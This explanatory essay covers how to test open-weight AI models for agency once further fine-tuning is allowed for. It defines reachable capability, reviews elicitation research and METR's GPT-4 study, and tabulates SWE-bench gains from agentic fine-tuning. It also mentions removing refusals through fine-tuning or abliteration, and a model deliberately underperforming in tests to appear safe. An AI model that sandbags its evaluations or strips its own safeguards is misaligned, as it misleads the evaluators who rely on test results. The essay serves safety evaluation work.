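# Testing open-weight AI models for agency under an assumed fine-tuning budget

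## Open weights, further training and models released as non-agents

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The developers of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the parameters on computers they control and let the public use the models only through a website, an app or a programming interface. The most capable models are still closed, but by October 2026 the open ones trailed by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. By then there was also a public fight over how to handle open models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had just argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it.

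Before publishing a model, a developer can test whether it acts as an agent, meaning that it carries out long tasks on its own rather than only answering questions or making predictions. A finding that it does not would be reassuring, but would apply only to the exact version the developer releases. People who download the model can train it further, and their version may behave quite differently. How much this weakens the test depends on how developers make non-agent models and on what it takes to turn one into an agent.

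### Weights, base models and assistants

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A computer can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly picking one, adding it to the text and running the function again. The weights are the numbers that determine what the function computes. A large model has billions of weights, which set the strength of the connections between the small processing units of its neural network. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the correct next word. The weights store everything the model has learned, so a copy of them is for practical purposes a copy of the model.

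Developers train a model in stages. In the first, called pre-training, they train it on billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If someone types in "How do I reset my router?", a base model may well continue with a second forum user complaining about the same router, since web pages often contain such exchanges.

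Post-training turns the base model into a chat assistant. Developers train it on a smaller body of material, chosen so that the most probable continuation of a question is a helpful answer. This stage needs less computing power than training the base model, though it takes a good deal of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who wants to modify an open-weight model can download the weights for free and pay only for further training, which costs less.

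### How a model becomes an agent

A model by itself only produces text. An agent pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, using tools and reacting to the results. A programmer builds an agent by putting a model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.

Suppose the task is to find out why a website has gone down. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of available tools, such as ones for running commands or opening web pages. The model's output might be a command to read the server's error log. The scaffold runs that command, adds the log to the text so far, and calls the model again. The next output might be a command to restart the database. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or reaches the step limit.

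Any language model will run in such a loop, whatever its developer intended, but many perform badly. A model can write commands in a format that the scaffold does not recognise, repeat a command that has already failed, or report success while the site is still down. Better instructions or a scaffold that tolerates more errors will fix some of these faults. Others need agentic fine-tuning, further training that makes a model better at acting as an agent.

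### Two kinds of further training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. For agents, these are transcripts of tasks done well, each containing the instruction, the commands and their outputs. The algorithm is much the same as in pre-training. It adjusts the weights to make each command more probable given everything before it in the transcript. People can write the transcripts by hand, but it is often cheaper to record a stronger model doing the tasks, which researchers call distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

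Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good work. It needs tasks, and some way to score attempts at them. If the task is to repair a piece of software, a program can score each attempt by running the software's tests. The model makes many attempts at the same task, with enough randomness that they differ. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the choices in the successful attempts become more probable and those in the failed ones less so, and the slightly altered model tries again. (An older form, which developers use to make assistants polite and helpful, takes its scores from human preferences instead.)

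This second method does not work if every attempt fails, because all the attempts get the same score and the algorithm cannot reinforce some over others. Trainers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning until the model succeeds occasionally, then switch to reinforcement learning.

### Counting successes over several attempts

Since a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, evaluators often report a figure called pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

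pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

The formula holds for a single task, but not for an average over many tasks. A model with an average success rate of 10% might succeed 20% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Its average pass@10 is then about 45%, while applying the formula to the 10% average gives about 65%.

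The right value of k depends on who is using the model and for what. Someone who can easily check each result, for example by trying an attack on a private copy of the target software, can discard nine failures and keep the one success. If a single failed attempt would alert the victim, pass@1 is a more realistic measure.

### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, but went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this with the release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. If someone had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version,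 but nobody would have had to install it.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who have already saved copies can keep them and share them again. The developer cannot monitor how others use a downloaded copy or close the account of someone who abuses it. Filters that block dangerous requests run as separate programs alongside the model, so a user who runs the model at home can leave them out.

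Safeguards inside the weights, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, last longer, but not indefinitely. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable such safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so practical defences can only make this harder. A lack of agency may be harder to undo than a refusal. Training away a refusal exposes an ability the model already has, whereas a model that is bad at long tasks may have to learn something new, and how much it has to learn will vary from model to model. In either case, the developer has to find out what fine-tuning can undo before publishing the weights, because very little can be done about a worrying result afterwards.

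### Proposals to build tools instead of agents

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems would be safer as tools than as agents, in a critique of a research group then called the Singularity Institute. His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide what to do with it. In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the user that calculation, while an agent carries out the action.

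Karnofsky thought the two steps were separable in nearly all modern software, and saw this as a reason for optimism because a programmer can always leave out the execution step. Several readers replied that a programmer can also put it back. Karnofsky had expected the worry that people would build agents anyway in a race for power, and answered that the right remedy was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. That answer is reasonable for a closed system, but the developer can no longer apply such measures once the weights are public.

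Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictures very advanced AI as a large collection of services. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* describes a service as delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document would be one example. Drexler treats agents as one product among many and argues that progress in AI does not depend on them. He also distinguishes the training method from the resulting system. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train parts of image-recognition systems that are not agents in any useful sense, so a developer's statement about whether it used the method is weak evidence about agency. Among the risks of a world of services, Drexler lists the possibility that the services could make dangerous agents easier to develop.

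The most detailed recent proposal comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts, one that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. They define agency by three properties, each a matter of degree:

- affordances, or the range of actions open to the system;
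- goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal;
- intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

They argue that a system needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers that worry them, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, and to have almost no affordances because it can only return probabilities. LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing it, was still training and evaluating the core components in July 2026, when it announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026).

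Bengio and colleagues also explain that a prompt can be enough to make a non-agentic model behave like an agent. A model trained only to predict human text has no goals in their sense, and usually gets them in post-training. But if a user writes a goal into the prompt, even a model without post-training will produce what a person with that goal would probably have written. They concede that their own design, Scientist AI, can be used in a similar way. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out each answer with a scaffold, and feed the results back in. Their main technical defence is a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates the chance of harm from a question or answer and blocks it above a set threshold. They add that technical measures alone will not be enough, and that laws and treaties are also needed. Like any other filter, the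 guardrail protects only where someone other than the user is running the system.

### What a test of non-agency might look like

A developer who wanted to publish a tool-like model could turn these definitions into a test. Evaluators might first give the model ordinary questions, with no scaffold or encouragement to act, and check whether its answers include attempts to act. They could then put it in a standard scaffold with a command line and a web browser, give it a hundred multi-step tasks, check the results with a program, and report both pass@1 and pass@10. To test for goal-directedness, they could remove a tool halfway through a task and record whether the model finds another way to reach the same goal.

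Suppose the model completes two of the hundred tasks and stops whenever it loses a tool. The developer reports that it does not act as an agent, which is a fair description of the shipped model. But the score does not show why the other 98 attempts failed. The model may have lacked the knowledge or the ability to plan. Or its plans may have been sound but its commands written in a form the scaffold could not read, which a little supervised fine-tuning would probably fix. Models with these two problems would get the same score at release but perform very differently a month later, once users had fine-tuned them.

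Evaluators want to know an open-weight model's reachable capability, which is the best agent performance anyone could get by modifying the shipped model within a stated budget. Testing the shipped model alone does not measure this, but evaluators can investigate it by doing some of the attacker's work themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model toward dangerous skills, a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning. This leaves the questions of how much can be learned from testing the shipped model about the agents other people could make from the weights, how large a budget evaluators should assume those people have, and how much the answer should count when a developer decides whether to publish.

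## Capability, propensity and what a model can be trained to do

A developer who reports that a model does not act as an agent could mean that it tends not to, that it cannot even with good prompts and tools, or that nobody could cheaply train it to. Only the third claim would reassure someone worried about what happens once the weights are public, and it is the hardest to test.

### What a model tends to do and what it can do

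A propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody has modified it or pushed it to behave a certain way. To measure a propensity for agency, evaluators could give a model access to a command line, ask it ordinary questions, and count how often it runs commands that nobody asked for. To measure its capability, they would tell it to complete a task, try several prompts and scaffolds, and keep the best result.

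The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, recommends measuring both capabilities and propensities. Capabilities show what harm is possible, and propensities help to estimate how likely it is. The paper adds that current tests cannot show that a model lacks a given harmful capability.

More capability never lowers a model's score on a test, but a propensity can lower it by being too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average. A reckless model picks the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one picks the certain $10, so both get the question wrong even though the arithmetic is easy. The paper therefore models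 success with a curve that peaks within an ideal band of propensity and falls on either side, in place of the usual curve that only rises with ability.

Agency works in much the same way. A model will fail at multi-step tasks if it never uses its tools, or if it starts running commands before it has read the instructions. If the tasks are also difficult, a low score could reflect either one of these tendencies or a lack of ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues dealt with this by writing questions so easy that ability was unlikely to limit the score. Evaluators of agency could include some tasks that need only two or three simple commands. A model that fails even those may not be attempting them, or may be using the wrong format.

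Propensities are also easy to shift. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes using system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's text, to move a model along a scale from −3 to +3. This is convenient for researchers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can write its system prompt too.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, including the prompt and the surrounding software, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". By trying they mean only that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, which evaluators can check by changing the input. For example, a model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and keep it when "plus" replaces the plus sign. On this account, a failure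 counts against a model's ability only if the model was trying. If a model fails 98 of 100 agent tasks, evaluators should therefore find out on how many of those 98 the model was trying.

### Reachable capability and the fine-tuning gap

Harding and Sharadin's definition covers the model as it stands. To include what other people could turn it into, let S(M) be the score of model M on a fixed set of agent tasks, with its weights unchanged and the best prompts and scaffold that evaluators can find. Let M′ be any modified version of M. The reachable capability of M on a budget B is then

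R(M, B) = the highest S(M′) over all M′ that cost at most B to make from M,

and the fine-tuning gap is R(M, B) − S(M). The budget covers more than computing power, since an attacker also needs data and skill.

Suppose a shipped model completes 2 of 100 tasks in a standard scaffold and 15 in a better one. Evaluators then spend $1,000 on fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version completes 55. S(M) is 15, R(M, $1,000) is at least 55, and the gap is at least 40. If they had tested the shipped model only in the standard scaffold, they would have reported a gap of 53 and wrongly credited fine-tuning with the 13 tasks gained from the better scaffold.

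Leaving the model alone costs nothing, so R(M, B) is never lower than S(M), and it never falls as the budget grows. With enough money to train a leading model from scratch, R(M, B) would be high for any M, even one whose weights were random numbers. A claim about reachable capability therefore means little without a budget. The gap can also mislead if reported alone. A model that completes 95 of the 100 tasks has a small gap, at most 5, because it is already a capable agent.

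The score of each version that evaluators build is a lower bound on R(M, B). They can never measure R(M, B) exactly, because there are always modifications they have not tried.

### Bounding what people could do and what the model might do

Joshua Clymer admits in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* to not knowing how to separate skills from propensities precisely. Clymer instead offers a practical definition, in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will get on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

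If the worry is that criminals will use a model to break into company networks, the measure of harm might be successful break-ins per month. Evaluators would build a similar but harmless task, such as attacking practice networks, and get the best performance they can out of the model. They would then use the result to estimate an upper limit on the number of real break-ins per month.

Deciding whether to release a model requires an upper bound on what it can be trained to do, but experiments on R(M, B) produce lower bounds. To infer an upper bound from these experiments, evaluators need some reason to think that attackers would not do better than the evaluators did. Clymer's reason is that a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, and its members are probably more skilled. If such a team cannot make the model dangerous, the terrorists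 are unlikely to manage it.

The comparison is safest when the model and its surroundings stay fixed. But fine-tuning methods and scaffolds keep improving, and Clymer doubts that a developer could assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. Evaluators can retest a closed model as methods improve, and its developer can respond to a bad result, but when they test an open-weight model before release, they have to allow for methods that do not exist yet.

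Clymer calls this human-bounding elicitation, because it sets an upper bound on how dangerous people could make a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation instead sets an upper bound on how dangerous the model might be by itself, if something it meets in real use triggers behaviour that did not appear in testing. For example, a model might deliberately do badly in tests to appear safe. Evaluators may fine-tune the model for either purpose, but the results measure different things. If a fine-tuned version completes 55 tasks, that is evidence of what an attacker could build, but not that the shipped model would start on such tasks unprompted.

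### Four models that could pass a test of non-agency

The models in this table are hypothetical. The first three would do badly on almost any set of agent tasks, and the last would do badly on tasks in the subject it never learned.

| Model | Propensity to act | Shipped capability, S(M) | Reachable capability, R(M, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raw base model that rambles when given tools | Low | Low, or moderate with worked examples in the prompt | May be high on a small budget |
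| An assistant trained to refuse multi-step tasks | Low | Low, unless a prompt gets round the refusals | Probably high on a small budget |
| A question-answerer that writes excellent plans but never executes them | Low | Depends heavily on the scaffold | May be high, at an uncertain cost |
| A model whose training data lacked a dangerous subject | May be high | Low in that subject | Low unless the budget covers the missing material |

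There is some evidence that a small amount of adaptation can make a base model, which only continues text, much better at a task. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested three base models on school mathematics. The models answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems correctly. The researchers then looked for the shortest program that would adapt each model to the task, counting any prompt, training examples or extra weights it contained. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. These problems take only a few lines to solve, so the result is only weak evidence about tasks that need fifty commands.

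The refusing assistant needs little further training to do what it refuses to do. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. Clymer notes that removing refusals takes very few examples, since "do not refuse" is a simple rule to learn. Harding and Sharadin find their definition awkward for a model trained so well that no prompt could make it try, since it seems odd to call such a model capable. R(M, B) avoids this problem, because if a little fine-tuning removes the refusals, the reachable capability is high whether or not we call the original model capable.

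The planner is harder to classify. If its plans consist of explicit steps, a scaffold can carry them out one at a time, much as Bengio and colleagues concede a user could do with their Scientist AI. In that case, S(M) was already high and the developer's scaffold was inadequate. But a model that writes good plans may be bad at noticing when a step has failed and working out what to do instead.

Reinforcement learning appears to improve a model's ability to recover from mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on multi-step tasks and compared its choices with the original's from identical situations. The trained model chose the better next action in 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a simple navigation game, so its individual choices were no better and perhaps slightly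 worse. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before each choice, the trained model chose better in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases, respectively. Continuing from these mistakes, it completed the coding task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the original. Evaluators who graded only a model's plans could not see how much of this skill it lacked.

A model with a gap in its training data may still be a good agent. If the developer removed all texts on virology, the model might book flights and repair software without trouble but fail at any task that requires knowing how viruses work. Fine-tuning on a handful of transcripts would not supply the missing knowledge, and reinforcement learning would have no successful attempts to reinforce. An attacker would have to provide the material, either as training data or through a scaffold that lets the model look it up. How much of the budget this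 takes depends on how much of the subject is publicly available. The evaluators' choice of tasks also matters, because this model would have a high R(M, B) for agency in general and a low one for the tasks that worried the developer.

### Teaching a skill or uncovering one

A model that cannot act can still need only a little fine-tuning to learn how. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned version as a different model with its own abilities, since fine-tuning differs only in degree from training a new model that starts from the old one's weights. But they add that needing very little computing power for fine-tuning, compared with the original training, is indirect evidence that the ability was already there. They suggest using the computing power needed to measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

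Whether fine-tuning taught a model a skill or uncovered one it already had affects what evaluators should expect, though it makes no difference to an attacker with a working agent. An existing ability should emerge after a few examples and carry over to tasks unlike those in training, while a new one will probably need more data and may work only on similar tasks.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes that training elicits a capability when it makes a model more likely to do something it could already do in a realistic number of attempts, and creates one when it enables the model to do something it previously could not do in that many attempts. Knowing the training method is not enough to tell which has happened, since supervised fine-tuning can pass on skills from a stronger model and reinforcement learning may only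 make existing behaviour more likely.

The mathematics shows why. Trainers usually penalise reinforcement learning for moving too far from the original model. If p(y) is the original probability of a response y, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result of training is a new probability

q(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the correct response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and earns a reward of 1, every other response earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the correct response by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 96%. Anyone who sampled a few thousand responses before training could have found the correct one, even though the ability looks new afterwards. If the original probability is one in a trillion, the same multiplication leaves it negligible.

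Li and Liu put long tasks that use tools in between. A successful run may require a chain of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling almost never completes it, even though the model can produce each step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with no chance to recover, finishes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 61% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in their trained agents. The original model rated the trained model's individual actions nearly as likely as its own, but training made complete successful runs vastly more likely.

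Researchers can test whether training only elicited abilities a model already had by giving the original model many attempts. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training only made the model more reliable. Results so far conflict. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of problems Qwen3-14B solved in one attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share it solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. *KARL* (2026) reports that, for agents that search for information, the trained model's best score in two attempts exceeded the original's best in sixteen.

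Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, think the type of task explains the difference. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 questions, one by reinforcement learning and one by imitating expert transcripts. They gave the original and both copies 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions that needed two searches, with the second search depending on the result of the first. The original solved 77, the reinforcement-learning copy 81 and the imitation copy 73. Reinforcement learning made no difference to the total solved on mathematics problems without tools, which were not part of the training.

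The gain of four questions is weak evidence. The reinforcement-learning copy solved five questions that the original never did and lost one, but on the mathematics problems it gained three and lost three, which suggests that much of this variation is chance. The difference between the two trained copies is stronger evidence. The reinforcement-learning copy solved nine questions that the imitation copy did not, and the imitation copy solved only one that the reinforcement-learning copy did not. Evaluators who had tried only imitation would have underestimated R(M, B). Reinforcement learning can also improve results in mathematics. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to models part-way through pre-training and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics.

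A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a better than even chance of failing 64 attempts in a row, so 64 failures do not show that it lacks the ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present. A low score on agent tasks usually supports only the claim that agency is not robustly present, which is weaker than what a reader may take "the model is not an agent" to mean.

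Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for a cut-off between shallow and deep adaptation and found no principled way to choose one. They define a model as adaptable to a task at a given score if a program below a given length can bring the model to that score. This is close to the inverse of R(M, B), with the score fixed and the budget measured in bits. The measure leaves out the work of finding the program, which may be considerable, but once someone posts the program online, anyone else can download and use it.

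They plotted score against program length instead of picking a threshold. SmolLM3, a small base model, kept improving at school mathematics until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After the developer's post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, but that post-training had included data for the same test. Developers could report R(M, B) in the same way, as the best agent score found at $100, $10,000 and $1 million. Releasing a model that becomes a competent agent for $100 is very different from releasing one that needs $1 million, and readers could use these scores to tell the two apart without first deciding whether fine-tuning had taught the model anything.

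## Whether testing only the shipped model says anything about risk

The argument against relying on tests of the shipped model has three premises:

1. People who download the weights can modify them.
2. Someone on a modest budget can turn some models that do not act as agents into ones that do.
3. The most severe harm from a release depends on what the modified versions can do.

If these claims are true, a low agent score for the shipped model does not put an upper limit on the harm its release could cause. This holds even if only some non-agentic models are easy to convert into agents, as long as the shipped model's score does not show which ones.

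### Who can modify a released model

Open weights can be modified, but most people who download a model have neither the hardware nor the experience to train it. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand modification, says this obstacle is shrinking and mentions two methods that need little compute. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, which takes much less memory than training the whole model. Abliteration removes the internal signal that leads a model to refuse requests. Users also don't have to modify a model themselves, since one capable person can do the work and share the result. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have already found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

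Developers could also try to make the weights resist further training. Papers that propose such defences often report that they survive thousands of training examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers tried to break them. An attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that survives thousands of steps, although collecting suitable training data could be harder.

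This research is mostly about keeping harmful knowledge and behaviour out of a model. Keeping agency out would be commercially awkward because many legitimate users want to train agents. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which sells a programming tool, turned the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 into its own coding agent.

### METR's 2024 study of GPT-4

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided early evidence on how much further training can add to agency. In 2024 it published a study of how large a safety margin evaluators should leave for later improvements to a model, including those made by outsiders who had stolen the weights.

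METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families. The agents had to solve programming puzzles, repair faulty servers, build small web services and answer difficult science questions using a browser. METR ran successive versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had stopped rising.

The GPT-4 base model, given an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, completed 5% (±2) of the tasks. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% (±6). METR puts the difference, calculated before rounding, at 26 percentage points, about the same gain as METR got from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

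METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It changed the format of the model's tool calls and added tools for editing files, browsing and looking at images. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. At every step, the agent proposed eight actions and took the one this second model rated highest. With these changes, the score rose 8 points to 38% (±6), but the increase was not statistically significant, so the true effect could have been zero or well over 8 points.

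METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model a much better agent once someone has competently trained it to be one. This suggests that the fine-tuning gap is largest for models that nobody has trained as agents, which is worrying for anyone who plans to release such a model as a harmless tool.

The large gain came from OpenAI's post-training, on an undisclosed budget, so the study does not show what an outsider could afford. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only by supervised training through OpenAI's interface, and full access to the weights might have produced a larger gain. About 60% of the final score came from question answering and reasoning, a share METR considered too large. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and thought better prompts would have narrowed the gap.

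More recent work supports that last suspicion. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran six open base models as agents without changing their weights. Each model continued a document that looked like an agent's log, with the first three steps written by another model. If it kept repeating a command or tried to finish without editing anything, it got one hint.

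The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that the agent must fix well enough to pass the project's tests. The base models fixed between 4% and 39% of them in a single attempt. Results depended heavily on the format of the log. On a sample of 100 bugs, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 4% when the whole log was in JSON, a data format, and 33% when the log mixed headings and tags. Evaluators who had tried only JSON would have reported that the model could barely act as an agent.

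Base models have also changed since GPT-4, because some developers now include records of agents at work in the pre-training data. When Qin and colleagues did this with their own model, its score rose from 10% to 27% during that stage of training, although they also began training it on longer texts at the same time. A model that its developer calls "only a base model" may therefore already have had a fair amount of training as an agent.

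### Scores before and after agentic fine-tuning

Several groups have since taken an open-weight model, trained it as an agent and published its scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after.

*Agent Data Protocol* (2025) converted 13 existing datasets, most of them containing records of agents at work, into a common format and trained Qwen2.5-Coder models to imitate them. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct without using a stronger model as a teacher. The model attempted thousands of programming tasks ten times each and was then trained on its 6,548 successful attempts. This raised its score from 11.4% to 20.5%, and two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 39.0%.

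Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 tasks using reinforcement learning alone. Training took six days on 64 NVIDIA H100 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also used reinforcement learning, but it started with the post-trained version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was already a good agent, and trained it separately in three scaffolds.

| Model and scaffold | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
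|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in SWE-agent | 2.2% | 40.3% | 38.1 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in OpenHands | 10.6% | 36.8% | 26.2 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-72B in a scaffold like SWE-agent | 11.4% | 39.0% | 27.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 23% | 42.2% | 19 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in OpenHands SDK | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 | 18% |

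The results broadly support METR's suggestion, since the models that started lowest gained most. Part of the reason is that a model that starts at 64% can gain at most 36 points. The last column adjusts for this by giving the gain as a share of the tasks the model had failed. The pattern remains on that measure, though it is weaker.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also shows something like METR's sequence within one model. Qin and colleagues report that the base version scored 34% in SWE-agent and the post-trained version 49%. Further reinforcement learning by Du and colleagues added 6 to 9 points in other scaffolds. Qin and colleagues warn that they tested their two versions under different procedures, so the 15-point difference is only a rough guide to the effect of post-training.

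This is not a controlled experiment, because the groups used models of different sizes and ages and very different amounts of training. The benchmark is also compromised. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that leading models could reproduce some official solutions from memory. To guard against this, Golubev and colleagues also tested their agent on newer bugs that were not in its training data. Its score rose from 14.5% to 35.0% on bugs from May 2025 and from 14.6% to 31.7% on bugs from June, so memorised solutions are unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

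The small gains in the last three rows are also weak evidence that a good agent has little left to gain, because better data and methods keep raising the results for older weights. Qwen3-32B reached 42% in DeepSWE. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* later raised that to 59.4% by training the model to imitate 155,000 successful attempts by a much larger model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which reached 40% in the table, scored 57.8% after imitation training and 61.4% after reinforcement learning in *SWE-Master* (2026). The scaffolds differed, so some of these increases may not be due to training. Still, if a developer had measured a 19-point gap for Qwen3-32B in mid-2025, that estimate would soon have been much too low.

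### When fine-tuning adds little

A low starting score does not guarantee a large gain. The approach that raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 2.2% to 40.3% on SWE-bench Verified raised a 7-billion-parameter model only from 7.3% to 9.1% on GAIA, a test of general assistants that combines reasoning with tool use. Most of the larger gains in the literature are in programming, where tasks are plentiful and a program can check the answers.

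The results of fine-tuning also depend on the training method. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B was so poor at agent tasks that reinforcement learning could not improve it. After training on example transcripts, reinforcement learning did improve it, and the two stages together added 18 points on average across the benchmarks. Together AI, by contrast, trained four versions of Qwen3-32B to imitate Claude models, then found that 100 rounds of reinforcement learning did not improve any of them.

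Gains can also disappear in a different scaffold. Du and colleagues tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another company had trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It scored 3.4 points higher than the original in Claude Code but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands SDK.

These failures show that converting a model into an agent takes some skill. They do not help a developer who has only the shipped model's score, because models with almost identical scores can respond very differently to training. In SWE-agent, the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters started at 0.4%, 2.0% and 2.2%, and after the same kind of training they reached 20.2%, 34.4% and 40.3%. Any of the three would have passed as a non-agent before training, and a developer could have inferred little from the starting scores about whether the largest model could become twice as good as the smallest.

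*Kimi-Dev* (2025) may be the closest published case to a tool becoming an agent. Its developers first trained a 72-billion-parameter model to repair software through a fixed procedure, in which the surrounding program chose each step and the model filled it in. They then fine-tuned it on transcripts of agents, without any reinforcement learning as an agent, and it fixed 48.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same transcripts fixed 40.2%. The larger model's size probably explains some of the difference, but its earlier training as a tool may well have helped.

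### Whether tampering reveals more than prompting

Prompting takes less effort than fine-tuning, and a developer might hope that enough of it would uncover the same abilities. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used eight unlearning methods, which try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, to make it forget potentially dangerous biology. They had 65 models to attack, including copies saved at different points in training and one model from earlier work.

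Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by altering its weights or the signals passing through its network. The test used multiple-choice biology questions, on which the original model got 70% right and guessing would get about 25%.

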